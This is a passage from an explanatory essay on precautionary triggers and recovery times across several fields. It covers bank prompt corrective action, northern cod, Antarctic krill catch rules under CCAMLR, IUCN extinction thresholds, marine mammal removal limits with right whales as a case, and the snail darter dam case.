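Recovery times for the rebuilt stocks vary widely. Pacific bluefin tuna reached a historic low in 2009 and rebuilt by 2024, a decade ahead of schedule. Yelloweye rockfish, which authorities declared overfished in 2002, has also rebuilt. Oregon's boats may land and sell it again in 2027, after 25 years, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon's yelloweye rockfish fishery to reopen after 25 years* (2026). Troy Buell, a state fishery manager, said scientists lost much of their information about the fish during the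 closure because most of it comes from commercial catches. A strict precaution can therefore delay the evidence managers need to decide when to relax it.

### Closing a bank before its money runs out

A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Bad loans reduce that capital, and any losses after it is gone leave the bank owing more than it owns. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so its insurance fund bears much of those losses. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties specific steps to a bank's measured capital.

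The table gives a simplified version, using capital as a share of total assets. Banks also have to meet ratios that give more weight to riskier assets.

| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
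| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Supervisors can require new shares, a merger or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | A receiver or conservator, normally within 90 days |

A receiver takes control of a failed bank, sells what it can and pays the creditors. Supervisors can delay this if they and the FDIC document that another course would serve the insurance fund better, but the law restricts how long they can delay. So the last trigger is at 2 per cent, the limit is at zero, and the response lag is about 90 days.

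Two percentage points are enough only if the bank's accounts are accurate and its assets hold their value for those three months. Take a bank that records assets of $100 million and debts of $98 million, which puts it exactly at the last trigger. If buyers will pay only $80 million for the assets, the bank has been insolvent for some time, and the shortfall is $18 million. Banks often recognise losses on their loans well after the borrowers get into trouble, so recorded capital tends to fall late.

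The 2008 financial crisis tested the system. In a 2011 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that bank failures since 2008 had cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Since 2007, every bank that failed after undergoing prompt corrective action for shrinking capital had caused the fund a loss. Other indicators of a bank's condition had given earlier warnings. The inspectors general of the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the FDIC also found that year that supervisors had generally closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly, but that losses were still large because capital is a lagging indicator. The trigger was too close to the limit to prevent large losses, even when supervisors followed the rule.

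Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 while its official capital ratios still put it in the top category. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the authorities closed the bank the next morning, so the 90-day period never began. A rule based on capital protects against a slow loss of value but does little against a run.

Most bank failures are repaired quickly. The FDIC typically closes a bank on a Friday and sells its business to another bank, which opens the branches on Monday. Insured depositors keep their money, and wages and bills are still paid. The FDIC refills its fund over several years by charging the surviving banks. But some people recover less fully than the banking system does. Shareholders usually lose their investment, depositors above the insured limit may lose part of their money, and some staff lose their jobs. A small firm may also lose the only lender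 who understood its business.

These losses are a reason to intervene earlier, and the Government Accountability Office recommended that supervisors consider adding triggers based on other signs of trouble. The argument against earlier intervention is that closing a bank is a precaution that is itself hard to undo. Early steps such as limits on growth avoid this problem, because supervisors can lift them when the bank improves.

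### Northern cod and the meaning of "recoverable"

A failed bank's customers can move within days because other banks have the money and staff to serve them, but a collapsed fish stock has to regrow from the fish that are left. Northern cod, the cod off north-east Newfoundland and southern Labrador, once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992, after the stock had shrunk by 99 per cent from its historical size, according to The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing*.

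The stock kept shrinking until 1995 and stayed low for the rest of the decade. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) shows that it grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, then levelled off until 2024. Small inshore fisheries continued in most years, but fishing has removed less than 5 per cent of the older fish a year since 2004, and most deaths had other causes. Natural mortality reached a rate of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, which would kill about 92 per cent of these fish in a year. Since 1995 it has averaged 0.47, or about 37 per cent a year. The water had turned extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, had collapsed in 1991. By the time the government acted, stopping the fleet could no longer bring the cod back quickly.

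The decision to reopen the fishery was based partly on a change in the limit. Scientists adopted a new model and a new limit in October 2023, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* was the first assessment to use them. Under the new limit, northern cod was no longer in the "Critical Zone", Canada's term for a stock below its limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The Government of Canada announces the historic return* (2024) reports that the minister ended the 32-year moratorium in June 2024 and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes. The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

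The latest assessment, from July 2026, estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes. That is 2.3 times the limit, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.7 times. The limit is 40 per cent of BMSY, and the "Healthy Zone" starts at 80 per cent of BMSY. The assessment gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in that zone.

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the improvement is mostly a change of benchmarks, and that the same amount of fish would have counted as critically depleted a few years ago. The old limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, which earlier models estimated at roughly 800,000 tonnes. The assessment partly supports Oceana's argument, since it reports that its picture of the stock has tended to improve with each revision by more than the change in biomass would justify. But Oceana goes too far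 in denying any meaningful increase, since the assessment's estimates rise by 60 per cent between 2024 and 2026. That rise is also uncertain, because data from tagged fish conflicted with the surveys and catch records, and scientists left out the tagging data since 2020 to make the model stable, without knowing what had caused the conflict.

Lowering a limit can be reasonable. If the sea now supports fewer cod, a target from the 1980s may be out of reach whatever managers do. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* describes reference points based on the largest sustainable catch as valid for only about 5 to 10 years, because predators, prey and the climate all change. But a stock that reaches a lower target has not returned to its earlier state, so managers who lower the limit after each collapse can record a full recovery while the sea holds fewer and fewer fish.

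The margin looks fairly generous. Canada starts the Healthy Zone at twice the limit, while the ICES formula would set the trigger only 23 per cent above the limit if σ reflected just the uncertainty in the 2026 biomass estimate (about 0.13). Including the uncertainty about where the limit lies raises σ to about 0.25 and the trigger to 50 per cent above the limit. However, Canada has yet to define a maximum fishing rate for this stock, so managers have no slope like the herring plan's for deciding how much to cut fishing when the stock leaves the Healthy Zone.

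The 2026 quota therefore depended on judgement. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, expects it to raise total removals by about 55 per cent, which would bring them to about 66,000 tonnes. The closest scenario in the assessment, 64,301 tonnes a year, gives a 5 per cent chance that the stock will be below the limit at the start of 2029. Oceans North wanted to keep removals at 42,867 tonnes, which gives a 3 per cent chance. The risk under the government's choice is thus close to the tolerance built into Bpa, and this stock took three decades to recover from its last collapse. The true risk is probably higher, since the projections do not directly include the uncertainty about capelin.

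Northern cod is also the most encouraging of several Canadian cod stocks. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the Critical Zone since 1990 and were at 30 per cent of their limit in 2025 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026). Cod off south-west Nova Scotia were at 24 per cent of their limit, according to *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026).

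A skipper who was 40 when the northern cod fishery closed was 72 when it reopened. For that skipper the loss was effectively irreversible, even though the stock has partly recovered.

### When small stocks grow more slowly

Most rebuilding plans assume that a small stock grows quickly for its size, because each fish has more food and space when there are fewer of them. Under depensation, also called the Allee effect, growth per head instead falls when the population is small. Scattered fish may struggle to find mates. Predators can also cause depensation by taking a larger share of a smaller stock. If they eat 50,000 tonnes of cod a year, they take 5 per cent of a stock of a million tonnes and half of a stock of 100,000 tonnes. Biologists see similar small-population effects in endangered species.

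Even mild depensation can greatly lengthen a recovery. A stock that must grow tenfold needs about 13 years at 20 per cent a year, and 47 years at 5 per cent. The harm is still recoverable in principle, but it is effectively irreversible for everyone who depended on the fishery. If depensation is strong enough, deaths exceed births once the stock falls below a threshold, and the stock then shrinks even without fishing.

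It is hard to tell how much depensation contributed to the slow recovery of northern cod. The stock was small in the same years that food was scarce, and a food shortage would have held back a large stock too. The 2026 assessment attributes most of the natural mortality since 2010 to capelin. The stock eventually grew from its 1995 low, so if a threshold exists, either the stock never fell below it or better conditions later lowered the threshold.

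One ICES workshop noted that depensation may be more important than people had thought. Another, the *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point*, recommended setting Blim above the depensation threshold whenever one exists and scientists can estimate it. Estimating it requires observations of the stock at very low numbers, which managers have only if an earlier margin failed.

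## Antarctic krill: a catch rule that names reversibility

Governments limited the catch of Antarctic krill without waiting to learn from a collapse how much fishing was too much. Krill are shrimp-like animals a few centimetres long, and many of the Southern Ocean's penguins, seals and whales feed on them. Trawlers catch them for omega-3 supplements, fish-farm feed and pet food. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the fishery under a 1980 treaty. Its members are 26 countries and the European Union, and it decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure.

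### A deadline for recovery

Article II of the treaty sets conditions for any fishing. Members must keep each harvested population large enough to keep producing young at a stable rate, and must maintain its relationships with the animals that depend on it. They must also prevent, or minimise the risk of, changes in the ecosystem that are "not potentially reversible over two or three decades", according to the convention text on CCAMLR's website.

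The rule's deadline of two or three decades sets how long a recovery may take before the harm counts as permanent, so effectively irreversible harm gets the same legal treatment as strictly irreversible harm. Without a deadline, a fishing country could describe nearly any damage short of extinction as reversible, for example by arguing that penguins might come back in two centuries. The northern cod moratorium lasted 32 years, so a similar collapse in the Antarctic would probably count as irreversible.

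The rule is still somewhat vague. Yelloweye rockfish took more than twenty years to rebuild, which would miss a two-decade deadline but meet a three-decade one. The word "potentially" also allows a change that could reverse in good conditions but hasn't. Members have to take account of environmental change as well as fishing, so if a warmer ocean slows recovery, they have a reason to allow smaller catches.

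### Choosing the lower of two harvest rates

The catch limit comes from a computer model of the krill stock. As CCAMLR (2025) describes the procedure, scientists start each run with a stock size picked at random from the plausible range. They project the stock forward for 20 years, and also draw the supply of young krill at random. They repeat this for different harvest rates, meaning the share of the unfished stock that fleets take each year, and then apply three rules:

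1. Find the harvest rate at which the spawning stock has a 10 per cent chance of dropping below 20 per cent of its median unfished level at some point in the 20 years.
2. Find the harvest rate at which the median spawning stock at the end of the 20 years is 75 per cent of that unfished level.
3. Use the lower of the two rates.

Suppose the scientists simulate the stock 1,000 times at each harvest rate (the figures here are invented). At a rate of 12 per cent, the stock drops below the 20 per cent mark in 100 of the runs. At 9 per cent, the median run ends with three-quarters of the unfished stock. Fleets may take 9 per cent, because 12 per cent would leave too little for predators.

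The 20 per cent rule protects the krill's own ability to reproduce. The 10 per cent chance covers two decades, so the rule is stricter than it sounds. If the risk were equal and independent from year to year, it would be about 0.5 per cent a year. The 75 per cent rule leaves more krill in the sea for other animals, whereas ordinary harvest rules usually aim for a stock at half its unfished size or less. It applies only to the stock in year 20, so an earlier dip is allowed if the stock recovers by then. The rules account for recovery time only in this indirect way. Neither includes an estimate of how long a depleted stock, or a penguin colony that had lost its food, would take to recover.

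In 2010 the commission's scientists estimated the unfished krill stock of Area 48, in the south-west Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, at 60.3 million tonnes. The resulting catch limit was 5.61 million tonnes a season, or 9.3 per cent of the stock.

That same year, a working group noted that krill numbers vary so much naturally that the chance of falling below the rule's 20 per cent mark may exceed 10 per cent even without fishing. If so, no harvest rate satisfies the rule, and applying it strictly would close the fishery.

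The krill limit is also a fixed tonnage that stays the same until the commission changes it, whereas the catch permitted under the herring plan shrinks with the stock. The krill limit still rests on a survey from 2000, although scientists did another in 2019, as Blue Marine Foundation's *Open Letter Regarding the Modern Reality of Antarctic Krill Fishing* (2026) complains. The later survey found about 63 million tonnes, according to The Fish Site, so the old estimate may still be roughly right. But krill numbers swing so widely from year to year that two surveys 19 years apart reveal little about the stock.

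### A trigger level taken from old catches

Fleets have never come close to catching 5.61 million tonnes, because a much lower limit also applies. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) limits the catch in Area 48 to 620,000 tonnes a season, called the trigger level, until members divide the larger total among smaller areas. The indicator is the season's catch, and the required action is to stop fishing.

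The commission set the 620,000-tonne figure by adding up the largest catch on record in each part of Area 48, whatever the year, rather than deriving it from krill biology. If one part had peaked at 300,000 tonnes in 1982 and another at 200,000 in 1987, the sum would be 500,000, even if the two together had never produced that much in one season. Corrected records later raised the sum for Area 48 to 676,303 tonnes, but the commission kept the original figure.

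It also kept the figure whenever it revised the catch limit, as CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) and the 2010 revision show.

| Year of revision | Catch limit for Area 48 | 620,000 tonnes as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.5 million tonnes | 41% |
| 2000 | 4.0 million tonnes | 16% |
| 2007 | 3.47 million tonnes | 18% |
| 2010 | 5.61 million tonnes | 11% |

The margin therefore grew much wider, although nobody had decided to be more cautious. The last three limits are all based on the 2000 survey, yet the highest is 62 per cent above the lowest because scientists changed their methods and models. With the limit this uncertain, a trigger just below it would have offered little protection.

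The resulting margin protects the regional stock well. A catch of 620,000 tonnes would exceed the 9.3 per cent harvest rate only if the stock had fallen below about 6.7 million tonnes, a ninth of the 2010 estimate. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) estimated 6.16 million tonnes in its smaller survey area, with a standard error of about three-quarters of the estimate. Under the ICES formula, an error that large would require a threefold buffer, so a ninefold buffer also leaves room for a serious decline.

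Until 2025, this margin also restricted fishing very little. Fleets caught 125,706 tonnes in 2009 and 498,350 in 2024, so the overall cap did not stop anyone from fishing. In the tolerable-chance formula, C was close to zero, which made a wide margin easy to accept.

### What a single total misses

Area 48 covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, but a breeding penguin has to find food within reach of its nest. A fleet can therefore harm a colony while barely affecting the regional stock. If a strait holds 2 million tonnes of krill and the fleet takes 260,000, the catch is 13 per cent of the local krill, above the 9.3 per cent rate, but only 0.4 per cent of the regional estimate. Currents may bring in more krill, which makes the local effect harder to measure.

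Members recognised this danger early on, and in 2009 they adopted Conservation Measure 51-07, which capped the share of the 620,000 tonnes that fleets could take from each subarea. The caps added up to 130 per cent of the total to give boats some choice about where to fish. The measure had an expiry date, which members extended by a year in 2021, 2022 and 2023. They failed to agree on another extension in 2024, and the measure lapsed at the end of that season.

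The next season's catches, in tonnes, looked very different:

| Subarea | Cap until 2024 | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula (48.1) | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands (48.2) | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia (48.3) | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| South Sandwich Islands (48.4) | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Area 48 | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

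In 2024 the fleet passed the peninsula's cap in May, caught nothing more there that season, and spent the winter off South Georgia. In 2025 it stayed by the peninsula, and half of that subarea's catch for the year came in June or later. The fleet caught about 258,000 tonnes in the Bransfield Strait, between the peninsula and the South Shetland Islands. That was twice the 2024 catch there and far more than the old cap for the whole subarea.

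The commission closed the fishery early for the first time on 1 August 2025, four months before the season was due to end. (The fishery report gives the year as 2026, but its catch table shows that the 2025 season ended that August.) Vessels report their catches every five days, so the commission responded quickly. The fleet exceeded the trigger level by 4,918 tonnes, about a day and a half of fishing at July's rate. The 2026 season closed on 12 August, again at the trigger level, according to *Antarctic Krill Fishery Closes Early for Second Consecutive Year* (Fish Focus, 2026).

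The rule for the total worked almost exactly as written, while catches near the peninsula more than doubled. Whether this has harmed predators is unclear. Mongabay's *Abandoning Antarctic krill management measure threatens conservation progress* (2025), a pro-conservation commentary, argues that fishing within the overall limit may still harm animals that depend on krill. The commission's scientific committee noted in 2022 that nobody had yet evaluated the effects of larger and more concentrated catches. However, the limit for the peninsula subarea under the 2000 rules was 1.008 million tonnes, nearly three times the 2025 catch. That is reassuring about krill across the subarea, but it doesn't show what happens around a single colony. If colonies did shrink and needed more than thirty years to recover, the fishery would have caused the kind of change that members must prevent under the treaty,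 without approaching the biological catch limit.

### How deadlock ended one rule and preserved another

Norway took 52 per cent of the 2025 catch. At CCAMLR's meeting that October, it proposed a new system for the peninsula with a permitted catch of nearly 1.2 million tonnes, as reported in Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). China, which took 37 per cent, objected that the trigger level dated from the 1990s. It also complained that many members demanded stronger evidence for krill management than for marine protected areas, according to the meeting record.

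Fishing countries want different things, though. South Korea asked for reference points for predators as well as krill, and for no significant increase in the trigger level. Chile, which also fishes for krill, has joined Argentina in proposing a protected area around the peninsula, and wants it to accompany any new catch rules. Even the largest krill company supports the protected area, which would close nearly 70 per cent of the waters where the company operates, according to Aker BioMarine's *CCAMLR 2025 a foundation built for Antarctic protection* (2025).

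Australia called restoring the spread of catches an immediate priority. *‘Very bad precedent’* (e-mc2.gr) quotes Tony Press, a former head of the Australian Antarctic Division, as saying that the 2024 meeting had set a very bad precedent, and it attributes the lapse to China and Russia. The commission's account names no country. WWF-Australia (2025) went further than most and called for a moratorium on krill fishing.

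Scientists have prepared parts of a replacement. In 2024 the scientific committee endorsed candidate management units around the peninsula, each small enough to have its own catch limit. Where an area has only one survey, the method uses the lower bound of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, the same allowance for error that ICES makes. The limits would change as new surveys came in and would be distributed to reflect where predators feed.

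Members met again in Hobart, Australia, from 19 to 30 October 2026. Norway's proposal for larger catches failed, and China and Russia again blocked the protected area, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. Members also failed to agree on how to spread the 620,000 tonnes, so fleets may take all of it from any part of Area 48 in the 2026/27 season. Russia's fisheries institute says in Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ* that the plans for the peninsula lack a sufficient scientific basis and that members should manage Area 48 as a whole.

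The 620,000-tonne cap stays in force until members agree by consensus to replace it, so deadlock has blocked Norway's proposed increase. The caps on each subarea expired because members had to agree to renew them and did not. Nobody had to take responsibility for loosening the rule, whereas a government that overrides a species' legal protection must take responsibility for doing so.

Members could have given the subarea caps the same open-ended wording. The argument for an expiry date is that it forces everyone to renegotiate, and the three extensions were meant to allow time for the new system. But an expiry date works only if every member would be worse off without a deal. Once the caps expired, fleets could fish wherever krill were easiest to catch, and the countries that wanted the caps back had to offer something in return. An open-ended rule would have avoided that, although some fishing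 countries might have rejected it in 2009.

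## Endangered species: margins that widen as extinction approaches

Fish stocks, krill and banks can recover, though sometimes slowly, but an extinct species cannot. A population may also be beyond saving well before its last member dies. The last dusky seaside sparrow, a small bird of Florida's salt marshes, died in 1987, but its extinction was already certain by 1980, when biologists could find only males. A rule for preventing extinction therefore needs a limit well above zero animals.

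### Where extinction begins

Chance alone can wipe out a small population. If ten animals each leave one offspring, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all the offspring are the same sex. For a thousand animals, the chance is practically zero. Close relatives also start to breed with each other, which tends to produce fewer healthy young and makes the next generation smaller and more inbred. A strong Allee effect, as in fish stocks, can also keep the population shrinking after people stop harming it.

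Biologists call the smallest population likely to survive the minimum viable population. They have to define "likely" with a probability and a period, and in 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer tentatively proposed a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. A common rule of thumb from around the same time is an effective population of at least 50 to limit inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long run. The effective population is usually much smaller than the head count because many animals don't breed. If it is a fifth of the head count, an effective population of 500 requires 2,500 animals. The minimum viable population depends partly on how much risk people choose to accept, and biologists can rarely measure it for a particular species.

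A species can also pass the limit before anyone notices. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species an area can support varies with roughly the fourth root of its size. By that estimate, clearing 90 per cent of a forest would leave room for only 56 of every 100 species. Most of the other 44 may survive the clearing itself, and some may last for decades. Ecologists call these pending losses the extinction debt. A count of living species changes too slowly to serve as a trigger here, whereas the area of forest changes at once. The delay also means that people can prevent some of these losses if they restore enough of the forest in time.

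### The Red List's probabilities

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by extinction risk in its Red List. Most of its criteria use population size, range or rate of decline, but criterion E uses the probability of extinction. The thresholds below appear in a summary sheet from the Cat Specialist Group and, for vulnerable species, in an explanation by Our World in Data. The last column converts each threshold into a constant yearly risk over the stated number of years.

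| Category | Probability of extinction in the wild | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically endangered | At least 50% | 10 years or 3 generations | 6.7% |
| Endangered | At least 20% | 20 years or 5 generations | 1.1% |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% |

Where the table gives two periods, assessors use the longer one, up to 100 years. For a whale with a generation of 30 years, the critically endangered threshold is a 50 per cent chance of extinction within 90 years, or about 0.8 per cent a year. A slow-breeding species can therefore enter the most serious category at a much lower yearly risk than a mouse, which is reasonable because it also takes longer to recover.

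Few species have enough data for such a calculation, so assessors mostly rely on the other criteria. Under one of them, a species with fewer than 50 mature individuals is critically endangered whatever its trend, though the Red List doesn't oblige anyone to act. The IUCN considers it essential to keep the central rules stable so that people can compare Red Lists over time. Canada's cod assessments lacked this safeguard when scientists changed the limit.

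### How many deaths a whale population can bear

American law does set a number. The Marine Mammal Protection Act, as Congress amended it in 1994, requires government scientists to calculate a potential biological removal (PBR) for each stock of whales, seals and other marine mammals. This is the largest number of animals that people can remove each year, on top of natural deaths, while the stock still reaches or keeps its "optimum sustainable population". In practice, that means a population at least as large as the one that adds the most animals each year. The formula is

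PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a cautious estimate of the number of animals. Rmax is the fastest yearly rate at which a small population could grow, usually set at 4 per cent for whales and 12 per cent for seals. Fr is the recovery factor, which must be between 0.1 and 1.

A whale stock with an Nmin of 1,000 and an Rmax of 0.04 could add about 40 whales a year while it is small compared with what its habitat can hold, so more than 40 human-caused deaths a year would make it shrink. The PBR is a trigger set below this limit, at 20 deaths a year if Fr is 1, 10 if Fr is 0.5 and 2 if Fr is 0.1. Fr defaults to 0.5 for threatened or depleted stocks and stocks of unknown status, and to 0.1 for endangered ones. The trigger therefore moves from half the limit to a twentieth of it as a stock gets closer to extinction.

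The allowance for measurement error is in Nmin, which is the 20th percentile of the population estimate, so the true number should be higher four times out of five. Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*, gives the formula as

Nmin = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

where N is the estimate and CV is its standard error divided by the estimate. If N is 1,000, a good survey with a CV of 0.2 gives an Nmin of 846, and a poor one with a CV of 0.8 gives 553. The poor survey cuts the permitted deaths by a third, so a fishing fleet that wants a higher PBR has a reason to support better surveys.

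The biologist Paul Wade chose these values by computer simulation and published the work in full in 1998. *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments*, a government report from 1995, describes the first version. Each trial simulated 1,000 populations. The program surveyed each population every few years with random errors, calculated a PBR from the result, and set the number of animals killed by people to equal the PBR on average.

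To choose the percentile, Wade set Fr at 1 and required 95 per cent of the populations to be within the optimum range after 100 years. Populations that started at the bottom of the range also needed a 95 per cent chance of still being in it after 20 years. The 20th percentile met both tests for CVs from 0.2 to 0.8. An earlier study had used the 2.5th percentile, which left nearly all populations well above the target. The ICES margin for fish uses the 5th percentile, so the whale rule leaves a smaller margin for measurement error. This is probably acceptable because new surveys keep correcting old errors and whale numbers change slowly.

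Wade then repeated the trials with faults that the simulated managers didn't know about, such as recording only half of the deaths. An Fr of 0.5 was low enough to pass these tests for both whales and seals, and it became the default for stocks of unknown status.

For endangered stocks, Wade instead required a 95 per cent probability that human-caused deaths would delay recovery by no more than 10 per cent, compared with a population that suffered none. An Fr of 0.15 met this requirement. But he hadn't tested this result against hidden faults, so the 1995 report recommended 0.1, the lowest value the law allows, for extra safety.

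The same growth model without random errors shows how much the recovery factor matters. In it, a whale population grows from 30 to 60 per cent of what its habitat can hold while people kill the full PBR each year.

| Recovery factor | Deaths allowed per 1,000 whales | Approximate years to recover | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-caused deaths | 0 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 2 | 22 | 6% |
| 0.15 | 3 | 22 | 10% |
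| 0.5 | 10 | 29 | 42% |
| 1 | 20 | 51 | 149% |

The very wide margin for endangered whales thus comes from a limit on how much their recovery may be delayed. Nobody estimated how much worse extinction would be than a slow recovery, or calculated the chance of extinction at each value of Fr. A quick recovery does reduce that chance, because the population spends fewer years at a size where bad luck could wipe it out. But the value of Fr for these whales came from a recovery-time test and was then lowered for safety as far as Congress allowed, to 0.1.

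Scientists can depart from the default recovery factor, and *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals* (Taylor, Scott and colleagues, 2003) proposes how. Bettridge allows a higher factor only when evidence confirms that the stock is in no imminent danger of extinction. In 1995, bowhead whales off Alaska were endangered but numbered at least 7,524, with a recovery factor of 0.5 and a potential biological removal (PBR) of 75.

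The formula also assumes that a depleted stock will grow once people kill fewer animals. If food has become scarce or an Allee effect has set in, the formula still produces a positive number of permitted deaths. Bettridge tells scientists to calculate that number anyway and warn that keeping deaths below it may not be enough. If the last survey is too old for a reliable projection, the PBR is undetermined, not zero.

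In that case, scientists sometimes calculate how small the stock would have to be for the known deaths to exceed the PBR. For harbour porpoises in the Bering Sea, old surveys gave minimum numbers 23 to 223 times that size, and the agency in charge accepted this as reassuring. For porpoises in the Gulf of Alaska, the ratio was 3.6, and the agency did not find this reassuring, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2026).

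### Right whales above the trigger

Human-caused deaths of North Atlantic right whales have exceeded the species' PBR for most of the time the formula has existed. In 1995 the PBR was 0.4 deaths a year, and people were killing an estimated 2.6. The PBR is now 0.73, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Right Whale* (2026), or about one whale every 16 months. A larger population explains about a quarter of the rise. Most of it comes from a higher assumed growth rate, which was 2.5 per cent in 1995 and must be about 4 per cent now for the figures to fit.

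Between 2017 and 2025, observers documented 25 right whale deaths from ship strikes and fishing gear, and 39 injuries from the same causes serious enough to count against the PBR. Together these come to about 7 whales a year, ten times the PBR. Another 16 deaths had no listed cause. Recent studies suggest that observers find only about a third of dead right whales. If that held for the whole period, the 41 documented deaths imply about 14 a year from all causes, and the undercount was worse than in Wade's trials, where half of the deaths went unrecorded.

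Even so, the population grew slowly from 1990 to 2011, so exceeding the PBR didn't immediately cause a decline. A trigger at a twentieth of the limit leaves room for some excess. That room disappeared when the whales' food moved in a warming ocean and they had fewer calves. Boston 25 News' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists* reports that their numbers fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2020. NEPM's *North Atlantic right whale population struggles to rebound* (2026) puts the latest estimate at 382 (±11), down from a recalculated 389 the year before. Only 73 are reproductive females. The last season produced 24 calves, the most since 2009, but two poor decades would undo the gains from a few good seasons.

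When deaths exceed the PBR, the stock becomes "strategic", but no fishery closes automatically. If fishing gear often kills animals from that stock, the National Marine Fisheries Service must convene fishers, scientists and conservationists to write a plan for reducing the deaths. *Can we manage marine mammal bycatch effectively in low-data environments?* explains that the PBR is a threshold for action and that the aim is to get deaths far below it. The data are also years old by the time they are published. The agency announced its final 2024 reports in April 2026, and they generally cover deaths from 2018 to 2022.

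Congress then added a much longer lag. In July 2022 a federal judge ruled that the agency's new rules for lobster fishing wouldn't reduce whale deaths quickly enough to meet the law. That December, Congress declared those rules sufficient until the end of 2028. The House has since passed a bill, now before the Senate, to extend that period to 2035, according to Global News' *Strong calving season provides glimmer of hope for endangered right whales*. At the 2017–2025 rate of documented cases, fishing gear would kill or seriously injure about 36 whales in those seven extra years. In January 2025 the agency also dropped a proposal to make smaller boats slow down near the whales.

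Fishing groups reply that closures and new gear are expensive, and that American boats are only part of the problem. A young male that died off North Carolina in January 2026 had become entangled in Canadian snow crab gear. Canada's part in the problem is a good reason for a joint plan but a weaker reason to wait, because a change of gear is far easier to reverse than the loss of breeding females.

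### A dam, a small fish and the exemption committee

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 contains a trigger with no numerical threshold. Federal agencies must make sure that nothing they build, pay for or license is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. The first major test involved the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. A biologist discovered it in 1973 in the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building Tellico Dam.

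In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the dam when it was nearly finished and had cost more than $100 million. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". This makes D infinite in the tolerable-chance formula, so no risk of extinction is small enough to accept.

Congress was not willing to go that far, and later in 1978 it created the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials who can exempt a project after weighing its benefits against the alternatives. The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption, because the dam's benefits didn't justify even the cost of finishing it. By that estimate, C was below zero, and stopping the dam would have been right even if the risk to the fish had been slight. Congress exempted the dam anyway, with a clause in a spending bill, and the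 reservoir filled that winter.

The snail darter survived, partly because of a rescue and some luck. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river, and others later found populations that nobody had known about in 1978. The government changed its status from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. The danger the Court acted on turned out to be smaller than it looked, but a rule that tolerates almost no risk of extinction will produce many such cases.

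In January 2025 a team that included the Yale biologist Thomas Near argued in *Current Biology* that the snail darter had never been a separate species. They concluded from its genes and anatomy that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which also lives west of the Mississippi. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who won the case for the fish, objected that merging species in this way makes it easier to weaken the Act.

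The answer affects how permanent the loss would have been. If Near's team is right, flooding the river could have destroyed a local population that people might have restocked from elsewhere. But the legal case may not have depended on there being a separate species, because the 1973 Act also protected groups within a species that live together and interbreed.

The committee's best-known later decision, in 1992, exempted some timber sales in northern spotted owl habitat, but the government later withdrew the exemption request. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least every three months. According to CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*, it held its first meeting in more than three decades on 31 March 2026 and voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activity under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico.

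The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and about 51 remain, according to KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026). Even if 51 were the minimum estimate, the usual formula would give a PBR of 0.1, or one death every ten years. KIOS reports that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reduced the population by as much as 22 per cent, and that scientists think losing one more whale could endanger the species.

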